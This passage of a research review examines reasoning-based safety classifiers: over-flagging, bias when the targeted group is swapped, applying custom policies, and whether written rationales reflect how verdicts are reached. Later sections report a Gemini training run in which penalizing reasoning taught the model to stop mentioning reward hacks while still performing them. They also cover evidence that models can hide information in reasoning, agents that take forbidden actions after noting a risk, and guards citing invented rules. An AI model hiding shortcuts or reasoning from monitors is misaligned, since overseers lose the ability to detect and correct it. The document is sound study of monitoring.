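The same check shows how much classifiers differ on difficult prompts. Of the 102 prompts the experts judged harmless, the small label-only guard Qwen3Guard 0.6B flagged 77. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers told to work through the context, the user's intent and the likely consequences, flagged 39. Gemini 2.5 Flash, following the same procedure, flagged 4. Telling a model to reason about intent evidently doesn't ensure it judges intent well.

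Zhou and colleagues also tested Aider, a coding assistant, with GPT-5-mini as its model. They built 482 harmless programming requests around fragments that had triggered refusals. Aider refused 191 of them (40%), and rewording the fragments eliminated 121 of those refusals.

### Tests that change one word

HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, includes sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four general models on 421 templates for such sentences, filling each with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. The correct label is the same for all seven, so if a model's verdict changes, the group's name affected the decision.

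All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck overall. But changing the targeted group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex didn't significantly reduce this gap, so the model could be given the right rule and still apply it unevenly.

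By contrast, changing only the group named in a sentence usually had little effect on false alarms. Many came from slurs that members of a group use for themselves, and from people quoting hate speech to condemn it. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 such quotations (16%). In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), an older Llama 3 model got 94% of them wrong. Newer models seem much better at telling a quotation from an attack, but the two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning.

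Wang and Song left each model's reasoning at its default setting and didn't compare results with reasoning on and off. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien at NVIDIA trained guards with and without reasoning, using the same base model and data. Reasoning improved performance, especially on XSTest-Resp and OpenAI Moderation, but they measured overall benchmark performance and didn't test whether a cue changed the verdicts. The Apple study found the opposite on XSTest-Resp, where reasoning more than tripled its guard's false alarms.

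XSTest could provide a more direct comparison, because each unsafe question is a small edit of a safe one. A guard that reacted only to the words shared by a pair would give both questions the same verdict and get one wrong. Guard papers usually report errors on safe and unsafe questions separately, so they don't show how often a guard gets both questions in a pair right.

The share of pairs a model gets entirely right can be estimated from its accuracy on each half. On HateCheck and a set of edited film reviews, Wang and Song found that this share was within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two accuracies. If the same holds for XSTest, the error rates that Islam and colleagues report imply that about 92% of pairs are entirely right for both ARBITER, which writes out its arguments (95.2% × 97.0%), and LR-GUARD, which replaces the written arguments with vectors (96.0% × 95.5%).

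## Do the gains carry over to rules the guard was not trained on?

Each pair of questions in XSTest keeps the rule fixed and changes the request. Researchers can also keep the request fixed and change the rule. A game studio may let its characters exchange slurs that a general chatbot would block, and a prosecutor may need a graphic description of an injury. If the studio's policy permits slurs, a guard that reads and applies the policy will allow the game's dialogue, but a guard that has simply learned to treat slurs as harmful will still flag it.

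Gains should carry over to rules the guard was not trained on if they come from a better grasp of harm rather than better-tuned pattern matching. Judges that don't write out their reasons do seem to do poorly on such rules. Alloula and colleagues found that judges told not to explain their answers did much worse when the policy contradicted the usual idea of safety.

### NVIDIA's controlled study

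The best evidence comes from *Safety Through Reasoning*, which compares two guards that NVIDIA's researchers trained from Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data. One was trained to give only labels, and the other to write its reasons before the label. The reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given the correct labels. The researchers filtered out poor examples, such as those that were repetitive or mentioned the labels.

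They tested both guards on nine standard sets and on two sets with custom policies:

- DynaGuardrail tests four policies, which cover general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection (attempts to override a system's instructions).
- CoSA has policies for five settings, including a game, a prosecutor's work and a film. Some of them permit content that WildGuard's data treats as harmful.

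The table shows F1 scores, averaged over four runs of each trained guard.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard tests | Custom policies | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
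| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

Full reasoning added 0.9 points on the standard tests and 3.3 on custom policies. Nearly all of the gain on custom policies came from CoSA, where the score rose by 6.4 points. Training on labels alone had barely changed the CoSA score, so what the guard learned from labels under one policy didn't help it with these new ones.

On DynaGuardrail, reasoning reportedly added only half a point. But the label-only guard's four published scores average 0.885, not 0.871 as printed, so reasoning may have made the guard slightly worse. The researchers attribute the small gain to overlap between DynaGuardrail's rules and those in the training data. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because WildGuard's list of harms has no category for financial or tax advice.

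### How solid is the CoSA result?

The reasoning guard's CoSA score had a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs, so the 6.4-point gain is unlikely to come from chance variation in how the guard worded its reasons. However, the standard deviation was measured by rerunning one trained guard, and scores could vary more if the guard were retrained.

CoSA also seems to be very small. Scores of 1.000, 0.973 and 0.944 keep recurring in its language setting, which would match zero, one and two mistakes if it has about 18 harmful prompts. The game and book settings account for three-quarters of the overall gain. If the game setting is about the same size, its rise from 0.720 to 0.865 represents fewer than ten corrected mistakes. The study doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so we can't tell whether the guard learned to permit what the game allows.

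When the researchers repeated the main experiments with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, reasoning raised its average on custom policies only from 0.831 to 0.834, while its average on standard tests rose from 0.807 to 0.830. This is the reverse of the pattern with Llama, though the researchers write that the same trends persist. Gemma's score on CoSA rose by 1.9 points, but its score on DynaGuardrail fell by 1.4, mostly because its score on tax advice dropped from 0.874 to 0.745.

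Training data can produce gains of a similar size. The researchers added 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot has instructions about which topics it may discuss. This raised the CoSA score of a Llama reasoning guard from 0.862 to 0.909. The dialogues give the guard practice in applying rules that change from one conversation to the next, though they don't teach it about harm. A label-only guard trained on them might have gained as much, but the study doesn't report results for one.

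A reasoning guard trained on only 500 examples scored 0.860 on CoSA, well above the label-only guard trained on the full dataset. A guard can't learn much about harm from so few examples, but it might learn to check the policy before deciding. The study reports no label-only guard trained on 500 examples for comparison.

### Short reasons and optional reasons

To see how much reasoning a guard needs, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its reasons from about 300 tokens to one sentence of about 15 tokens. Guards trained on the short reasons did just as well on standard tests but lost most of the gain on CoSA. One sentence is enough to note that a request seeks help with violence, but applying an unfamiliar policy may take several steps, which is where Na expected reasoning to help. Full reasoning increased the time per request by 171%, compared with 35% for one sentence.

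The researchers also trained a guard to work with or without reasoning, using reasons for a random half of the examples and only labels for the rest. A marker in the prompt turns reasoning on or off. On standard tests, this guard did equally well either way, and slightly better than the guard trained only on labels. The small gain on these tests seems to come from training on reasons, not from writing them at run time.

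On CoSA, the same guard scored 0.832 with reasoning off and 0.865 with it on. Gemma's two-mode guard scored 0.797 and 0.842. Each guard uses the same weights in both modes, so the difference most likely comes from writing the reasons. This is the study's clearest evidence that written reasoning helps a guard apply unfamiliar rules. But turning reasoning on lowered Gemma's DynaGuardrail score from 0.865 to 0.829, so its average across the two sets barely changed.

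### gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's policy

NVIDIA trained its guards on a dataset with one list of harms and then gave them other policies. Other developers train guards specifically to read whatever policy an operator supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this kind of guard with a traditional classifier, which has to infer the rules from examples. If the policy changes, the developer of a traditional classifier has to label new examples and retrain it, while an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy text.

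The guard comes in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, and writes a chain of thought before giving its verdict. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts applying a policy.

In OpenAI's own test, a model receives several policies at once and labels the content under each one. The figures, from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), are the percentage of items on which every label was right.

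| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1 |

Training on policies raised the accuracy of the two gpt-oss models by 12 to 14 points. Every model in the table reasons before it answers, so the results are evidence that this training helps, but not that reasoning does. Even the best model got at least one label wrong on almost half the items.

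OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Performance on the public ToxicChat test is consistent with this. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored an F1 of 79.9, while the 8B guard that Islam and colleagues trained without reasoning on ToxicChat's own examples scored about 81.

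The guard is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in risky areas, such as biology, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI also warns that the chain of thought can contain rules that aren't in the supplied policy, much as o1 sometimes invented policies.

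### YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict first

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard also accepts new rules at run time, but it doesn't reason before it decides. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *YuFeng-XGuard* that the model's first token is the category of harm, or "safe", and that it can then write an explanation if the operator wants one. Its good results in the comparison by Wu and colleagues therefore aren't evidence that reasoning at run time helps.

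Alibaba taught the 8B version to follow new rules by training it on examples in which the rules determine the label. Another model took a text with a known label and wrote rules that either kept or reversed that label. For a harmless text, it might write a rule banning that kind of content. The model then judged the text again using only the text and the new rules, and Alibaba removed examples with inconsistent answers. A guard can't learn these examples by associating words with labels, because the same text can have either label depending on the rules.

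The researchers built two tests of this ability. One adds new rules for an online shop, and the other widens or narrows existing categories of harm. The table shows F1 scores for two guards and for Alibaba's general Qwen3 models.

| Model | Reasons before verdict | New shop rules | Widened or narrowed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 0.81 | 0.66 |
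| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | No | 0.91 | 0.75 |

With reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 model's recall on the shop rules rose from 32% to 86% while its precision stayed at 99% or above, so it caught far more violations with few false alarms. But YuFeng-XGuard, which shares the Qwen3 architecture, did almost as well without reasoning first. Its training on changing rules seems able to replace most of what reasoning adds here.

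The results for widened and narrowed categories are less impressive than they look. Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B had 95% recall and 50% precision, which suggests that roughly half the items are violations and that it flagged nearly everything. If half are violations, flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's score. Qwen3 8B with reasoning would have flagged about three-quarters of the permitted items, and YuFeng-XGuard about half.

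Alibaba also tested whether YuFeng-XGuard would do better if it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. After ordinary training on part of the data, explaining first lowered F1 from 80.6 to 78.3 on standard tests of responses and made almost no difference on prompts. After additional reinforcement learning, the two orders scored about the same on both, and the researchers kept the faster one, which gives the verdict first. They also caution that the guard may struggle with ambiguous or contradictory rules.

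YuFeng-XGuard did much worse in an outside test. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran it on DynaBench, a public test of user-written policies. The guard was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and caught only 22% of violations. DynaGuard, an 8B guard introduced with DynaBench in *DynaGuard* (2025), was right 80% of the time, but it had trained on similar examples. YuFeng-XGuard also expects rules in a particular format, so some of its failures may come from how the researchers presented the policies.

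### What reasoning adds to a guard trained on many policies

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Capital One, directly compares a 4B guard model with reasoning on, off, or used only for decisions the model predicts will be difficult. The researchers trained the model to judge text against a list of policies, and kept 20 categories of content out of training for the main test.

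Reasoning raised F1 from 86.6 to 88.2 on these new policies and from 89.8 to 90.0 on standard tests. The pattern resembles NVIDIA's, but the gain is smaller. Before the final stage of training, reasoning made little difference on easy cases but added 7 to 9 points on hard ones, which the researchers defined as those on which three other models tended to disagree.

Late in training, when the guard chose to reason, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases but made a correct one wrong in about 17%. On the new policies, the guard that chose when to reason was as accurate as one that always reasoned, while reasoning about only a third of them.

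On XSTest's prompts, reasoning raised AdaGuard's F1 from 87.3 to 91.7. AprielGuard lost three points on the same test when it reasoned, so the effect of reasoning on lookalikes apparently varies between guards. WildGuard, which outputs only labels, scored 93.2 on XSTest, higher than every version of AdaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. On the new policies it scored only 77.5, while gpt-oss-safeguard reached 86.7. Each guard did best on the kind of test its training had prepared it for, as WildGuard was trained on lookalikes like those in XSTest and cannot take a policy as input.

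More reasoning didn't always improve F1 on the new policies. At low, medium and high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B wrote about 200, 570 and 1,600 tokens per request, and its F1 was 86.7, 86.6 and 77.7. Some of the longest outputs may have hit a length limit before giving a verdict, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect worse judgment. DynaGuard scored 79.6 without reasoning and 79.4 with it.

A guard can also learn to apply written policies without writing out reasons. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9B guard to output only a verdict, using policies that contradict one another so that memorizing any single policy would give wrong answers. They report that the guard matches or beats much larger general models in seven areas, including hate speech and drug sales. Because these are familiar kinds of harm, the result is stronger evidence that the guard can apply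 a new definition of hate speech than that it can apply a rule about something entirely new.

### Do guards use the rule they are given?

A guard can score well on custom policies without using them, because its usual criteria for harm may happen to give the right answer. When Li and colleagues deleted the one rule that a request broke, DynaGuard 8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3 4B changed its verdict more often, with or without thinking, even though DynaGuard had been trained on user-written policies. DynaGuard seems to have kept flagging content that met its usual criteria for harm after the policy no longer prohibited it.

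Another test changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Qwen3 4B gave consistent verdicts 80% of the time without thinking and 89% with it. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. GuardReasoner 3B was the least consistent, at 66%, although it reasons before every verdict. Its training data didn't include changing policies, so it may have learned to reason about harm in general rather than about the rules it is given. Reasoning over a long list of rules can also backfire, as research on CADA found.

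### Following a rule and understanding harm

Success with new rules is good evidence that a guard can adapt to different rules, but weaker evidence that it can recognize harm, because many rules have little to do with harm. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating in a game. In one of Alibaba's examples, an online shop bans hunting tools, and YuFeng-XGuard flags a request to advertise a mousetrap that also catches weasels. That may be correct under the shop's rule, but the advertisement poses little danger.

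Some rules call for keyword matching. Another of Alibaba's sample policies bans any topic related to guns, so a guard that followed it perfectly would flag a student's question about the history of muskets. Conversely, a guard that recognizes harm well could do badly on CoSA if it still flagged slurs as harmful in a game that permits them.

A guard that understands why a text breaks a rule should at least be able to point to the part that breaks it. Wu and colleagues asked 18 guards to quote the evidence for their verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard 8B did best, but its quotations overlapped very little with the annotators', with a word-level F1 of 12% to 15%. Part of the gap may reflect differences in how much text the guard and the annotators quoted.

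A better test would judge each lookalike under two policies. The question about killing a Python process should pass under a ban on helping with violence, but not under a ban on giving computer support. A guard that reacts to "kill" would wrongly block it under the first policy, and a guard that ignores the policy would wrongly allow it under the second. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guards in a similar way, using pictures whose right answer reverses when the policy changes. Testing a text guard on such pairs with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning helps it understand the request, the rule or both.

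## Do the written reasons show how the verdict was reached?

Operators may want a guard to write out its reasons even if this doesn't make it more accurate. A moderator can read them when checking a verdict, and a user can point to a mistake in them when appealing a blocked request. Both uses depend on how closely these written reasons, called the guard's rationale, reflect how it reached the verdict.

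### Plausible, consistent and faithful

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill my neighbor's dog without anyone finding out?" A guard writes that the user wants to secretly kill someone else's pet, which is cruel and illegal, and labels the request harmful. This rationale is *plausible*, because a reader would find it convincing, and *consistent* with the verdict, because the verdict follows from it.

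Now suppose a researcher changes the question to "How do I make sure my neighbor's dog never wakes up again, without anyone finding out?" and the guard labels it harmless. The cruelty, the crime and the secrecy are still there, so they weren't enough to make the guard flag the first version, and the word "kill" made the difference. The rationale is therefore not *faithful*, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the verdict. "The request contains the word 'kill'" would have been a more faithful rationale, though few readers would accept it as a good reason.

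Anyone can judge whether a rationale is plausible and consistent by reading it, but testing whether it is faithful requires an experiment, such as rewording the request.

A rationale can be unfaithful because the guard's verdict was already fixed before it wrote anything, so the rationale had no effect. A rationale that does determine the verdict can also be unfaithful if it leaves out what shaped the rationale itself. For example, the word "kill" might lead the guard to write that the user intends violence, and that sentence might then lead it to the label "harmful". So writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. YuFeng-XGuard's explanations come after its verdicts, but they could still correctly describe what caused those verdicts.

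### Why guards learn to justify labels

Reasoning guards are usually trained on reasons written with the correct label already available, which makes unfaithful rationales likely. GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the reasons for GuardReasoner's training examples, and DeepSeek-R1 had them when it wrote the reasons for the guards in *Safety Through Reasoning*. NVIDIA's researchers filtered out reasons that mentioned the label, but the remaining reasons were still written to support a conclusion fixed in advance.

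A guard trained on such texts learns what a good justification looks like. It can score perfectly in training by giving the right label and a convincing argument for it, even if the argument played no part in its choice. The texts also describe how a much larger model would justify the label, and a small guard may base its label on something else.

Islam and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ARBITER by having the base model write arguments for both sides without seeing the label. But some of the model's comparisons presumably favored the wrong side, and every training example ends with the correct label. Those mismatched examples teach the guard to give verdicts that contradict its reasoning. The alignment term in ARBITER's loss counteracts this, but it also makes the reasoning depend on the label again.

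They also point out that developers of reasoning guards generally don't test whether the rationales are faithful. ARBITER's explanations are easier to test because it lists the words or phrases that make a flagged request unsafe, and a researcher can check whether the verdict depends on them. Islam and colleagues report that it does. They also compare the lists with the phrases marked in the datasets and get an F1 of 78.1 on WildGuard's test prompts. This comparison is closer to a test of plausibility, because it measures whether the guard cites the expected phrases, not whether it used them.

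ARBITER's list of phrases can be faithful even when its verdict is wrong. If ARBITER flagged the question about killing a Python process because of the word "kill" and listed that word, the list would accurately reveal a keyword-driven error. However, the test covers only these phrases, which ARBITER writes after its label, so it doesn't show that the arguments ARBITER writes before the label are faithful.

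### LeanGuard's two tests

Na argues in the LeanGuard paper that reasoning guards usually decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Let ŷ₀ be the label that a guard would give from the request alone, and ŷ the label it gives after writing its reasons. Suppose the two nearly always match:

P(ŷ = ŷ₀) ≥ 1 − ε

If ε is small, reasoning rarely overturns a first impression, so it can rarely correct a wrong one. Na tries to estimate ε in two ways.

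In the first test, the guard writes new reasons for the same request several times, and a majority vote of the verdicts decides the final one. The final verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

In the second test, Na trained a linear probe to read the guard's verdict from its internal state just before it gave that verdict. Na then applied the probe to states from early and midway through the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both at the early point and at the end. Na concludes that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes its reasons.

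This conclusion goes further than the results. The resampling test shows that verdicts are stable, but a stable verdict can still depend on reasoning. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper ten times will probably get 4,042 every time, but will still need the paper. Similarly, a guard could work out in each chain of thought that "kill" refers to a computer process. Both verdicts that Na compares come after reasoning, so the test never measures ŷ₀.

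Majority votes also hide some of the variation between chains. If 80% of the chains for a request end in "harmful", a majority vote of five will be "harmful" about 94% of the time. A change on 5% of inputs isn't negligible when most of the gains that papers credibly attribute to reasoning are only a few points. The 5% could be concentrated among ambiguous requests, which would include many lookalikes, but Na doesn't break the figure down.

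Estimating ε directly requires one model's verdicts with and without reasoning. The Apple study, *Reasoning's Razor*, provides these for untuned Llama 3 8B. Its counts add up to 1,811 verdicts changed by reasoning out of 14,022 items, or 13%. Reasoning evidently can change many verdicts, but this doesn't settle the question for Na's guard, because the untuned model had no guard training.

The probe result has other weaknesses. Na gives one average confidence figure for each point in the reasoning, which could stay flat while the confidence for individual requests changed. If one request went from 0.94 to 0.40 and another from 0.40 to 0.94, the average would be 0.67 both times, although both verdicts had reversed. The probe might also be detecting the topic instead of the verdict. A request's topic stays the same throughout, and earlier work found that probes which seemed to detect harmful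 intent had mostly learned vocabulary. Na could check for this by applying the probe to lookalikes, which share a topic with harmful requests but should get the opposite verdict.

### An experiment that would settle it

Apple's researchers found that a model's score could rise from 9% to 99% as it reasoned about a harmless request. This seems to contradict Na, but both could be right, because Apple's averages cover only false alarms, while Na tested inputs in general. If most verdicts are settled early and a minority shift a lot during the reasoning, Na would find stability on average and Apple's researchers would find movement among the errors.

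They also measured different things. Na read the guard's internal state while it was reasoning normally, whereas Apple's researchers interrupted the reasoning to get a label. Training rarely includes such interruptions, so some of the sudden jumps may come from the interruption rather than from a real change in the model's judgment.

A better experiment would use a guard that developers have trained to work both with and without reasoning, such as NVIDIA's two-mode guard:

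1. Record the guard's verdict on every test item in both modes. The share of verdicts that differ is a direct estimate of ε.
2. Read the score at several points in the reasoning for all items, including those the guard gets right, and report lookalikes separately.
3. Replace the guard's reasons with reasons for the opposite label and see whether the verdict follows. As a control, replace them with irrelevant text of the same length.
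4. Reword a surface cue, for example by changing "kill" to "terminate". Whenever the verdict changes, check whether the original rationale mentioned the cue.

If the guard's verdicts don't follow the replacement reasons in step 3, the written text probably has little effect on them. If they do, the verdicts can depend on the text, though the guard's own reasons might still be a product of its first impression. The control matters because a guard could benefit from the extra computation without using the content of the text. LR-GUARD's developers ran a similar test by swapping vectors between requests.

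Step 4 tests whether the reasons reveal the cause of the verdict, which the other steps can't show. Researchers could start with the audit by Feng and colleagues, in which adding a refusal made GuardReasoner 8B pass 16% of the harmful responses. For each of these errors, they could check whether the guard's reasons mention the refusal.

### Reasons that contradict the verdict

A guard's label sometimes contradicts its written reasons. In the ConsisGuard paper, Wang and colleagues call this under-enforcement when the reasons identify a harmful risk but the label is "safe", which lets harm through. The opposite case is over-enforcement, in which the reasons support a harmless reading but the label is "unsafe", so the guard blocks users for no stated reason.

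If a guard writes that a request seeks help with a crime and then allows it, the stated reasons can't have produced the verdict. When the reasons and verdict agree, that is much weaker evidence that the reasons produced the verdict, because they would also agree if the guard had decided first and then written a justification.

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues have a language model score each output in two respects. Policy grounding is how well the reasons apply the written safety policy. Decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the reasons, on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average:

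consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

An output whose reasons flatly contradict its verdict gets an entailment score of 1 to 3. An output counts as a failure if its score is below a threshold that the researchers chose using separate data.

Their training method has two parts. In the first, the researchers give DeepSeek-R1 the policy, the text and the correct label, and it writes reasons. They keep only examples with high consistency scores and train the guard on them. In the second, they look for the attention heads that matter most for writing the reasons and those that matter most for choosing the verdict. They summarize the activity of each group as a vector, then train the guard to keep both vectors, and the difference between them, close to values taken from highly consistent examples.

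Both kinds of failure remained after ordinary training on reasons. Filtering the examples reduced them, and the second part of the method reduced them further. Wang and colleagues show these failure rates only in a chart, but they tabulate average consistency scores. The figures below are for prompts.

| Training | 3B: consistency | 3B: F1 | 7B: consistency | 7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45 | 56.9 | 8.02 | 69.9 |
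| Full method without the filtered reasons | 8.53 | 74.1 | 9.13 | 75.9 |
| Full method without the internal alignment | 8.20 | 80.6 | 9.11 | 81.1 |
| Full method | 8.86 | 81.0 | 9.39 | 81.6 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from the filtered reasons. Internal alignment adds about half a point or less to F1 and 0.3 to 0.7 points to consistency. The smaller consistency gains are hard to interpret because another table in the paper gives the untrained 7B model a score of 8.39 instead of 8.02, a larger difference than the 0.28 points that alignment adds at 7B.

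The scores also favor the method, since the researchers used the same kind of score to select the training examples and to evaluate the result. They acknowledge that a model's scores may be biased and shouldn't be treated as ground truth. Higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts. When they replaced their internal alignment with DPO, the preference method, the 7B guard scored 9.65 for consistency, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 80.7.

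The instructions to the scoring model mix consistency with good judgment. Under them, the model deducts three points if a guard calls something harmful merely because of one neutral word. This is a sensible rule for judging requests, but it penalizes a guard for accurately reporting a keyword-driven error. If "kill" caused the verdict on the Python question, a guard that gave that reason would lose points, but it could score well on entailment if it made up a hacking plot instead.

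The alignment step also doesn't show that the guard's reasons determine its verdicts. It makes the guard's internal activity resemble that of consistent examples, but this could happen without the verdict depending on what the guard wrote. Replacing the reasons, as in the experiment above, would test this directly.

AI agents can show the same kind of gap. *Mind the GAP* (2026) searches agents' reasoning for set phrases about risk to find cases in which an agent acknowledges a risk and then takes the forbidden action anyway. This method depends on a good list of phrases, and it might also flag an agent that mentions a risk to explain why it doesn't apply.

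### How often do models leave out what influenced them?

*Mind the GAP* cites a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models used a hint to answer a question, their chains of thought mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A surface cue in a request is like a hint, so a guard could plausibly use one without mentioning it. But the figure comes from other tasks and models, so it isn't an estimate of how often guards mention the cues they use.

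*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites evidence that language models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary. It suggests that tests that compare the stated reasons with the answer may therefore underestimate how unfaithful the reasoning is.

Training can make this worse, as Google found by accident. A model engages in reward hacking when it gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

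- Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. The penalty that did cover the reasoning therefore probably taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. This was one small run, on a model that Google didn't release.

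Guard developers could make a similar mistake. If they reward rationales that sound careful and penalize those that mention a suspicious word, a guard may learn to write about intent and context while still reacting to the word. ConsisGuard's filter is a milder version of this, because it selects among texts written by another model and doesn't penalize what the guard writes.

There is also some reassuring evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that reasoning models have difficulty shaping their written reasoning when told to, so they should also find it hard to conceal things in it. But the ability varies, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't yet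 exist.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They base this on two abilities that make monitoring harder, though they call these imperfect indicators. One is the ability to solve problems without writing anything down, which improves as base models get better at predicting text. The other is a model's control over its chain of thought, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

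Reasoning guards have both features to some degree. They learn from model-written text, and they can usually classify a request without written steps. When a guard can reach a verdict without writing a rationale, the rationale it writes need not reflect how it reached that verdict. The rationale is more likely to matter to the verdict when a policy takes several steps to apply, as in the pharmacy case.

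Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasons. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The reward requires neither correct labels nor a monitor that the model could learn to fool. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning they had made less informative, for example by training one against a monitor, and it improved monitoring in every case. In ordinary models, the reward made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

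The reward concerns what the model will do, right or wrong, so it is consistent with Na's point that a guard's reasons can't add information about the correct label. If the reward worked for guards, it should reduce the contradictions that Wang and colleagues found. But a guard could earn it by deciding instantly and stating the decision in its first sentence, so the reward wouldn't guarantee that the reasons had produced the verdict.

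### What an auditor or an appellant can learn

A rationale that may be unfaithful can still contain checkable claims. If it describes a question about killing a Python process as a question about killing a person, anyone can see the factual error. If it cites a rule, the user can check whether the operator's policy contains that rule. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard may cite made-up rules. Either error gives the user good grounds for an appeal, even if the stated reason wasn't the real cause of the verdict.

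Contradictions between the reasons and the verdict are also useful to an auditor, who can look for them without knowing the correct labels. A "safe" verdict after reasons that describe harm may mean a dangerous request got through, and an "unsafe" verdict after reasons that describe an innocent purpose may be a false alarm. An operator could send both to a human reviewer. This wouldn't catch cases where the guard misreads a lookalike and labels it accordingly, because the reasons and verdict would agree.

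An auditor can also use a rationale to choose what to test. If the stated reason for flagging a request is that the user wanted to avoid detection, the auditor can remove the words about detection and run the guard again. If the guard still flags the request, that reason wasn't necessary for the verdict, although another reason in the rationale might have been enough. The auditor can then change other parts of the request, including suspicious words that don't appear in the rationale.

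Na accepts that readable reasons are useful for audits even if they don't change the verdict, and suggests using a fast label-only guard and generating a rationale only when someone asks for one, which would take much less compute. But if a second model wrote the rationale, it could only explain why the label might be right, because it would have no access to how the guard chose it. That explanation could help a reviewer decide whether to uphold the verdict, but an operator shouldn't present it to a user as the reason for the block.

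A convincing rationale might also lead reviewers to uphold a wrong verdict. Reviewers could guard against this by judging the request before reading the rationale, then checking the rationale for anything they missed.

Auditors should be especially careful not to assume that a factor was irrelevant because the rationale doesn't mention it. If a model such as Hy4 Preview allows a hateful statement about women and its reasons never mention women, the group may still have affected the verdict. To find out, an auditor would have to change the group and run the model again, as Wang and Song did.
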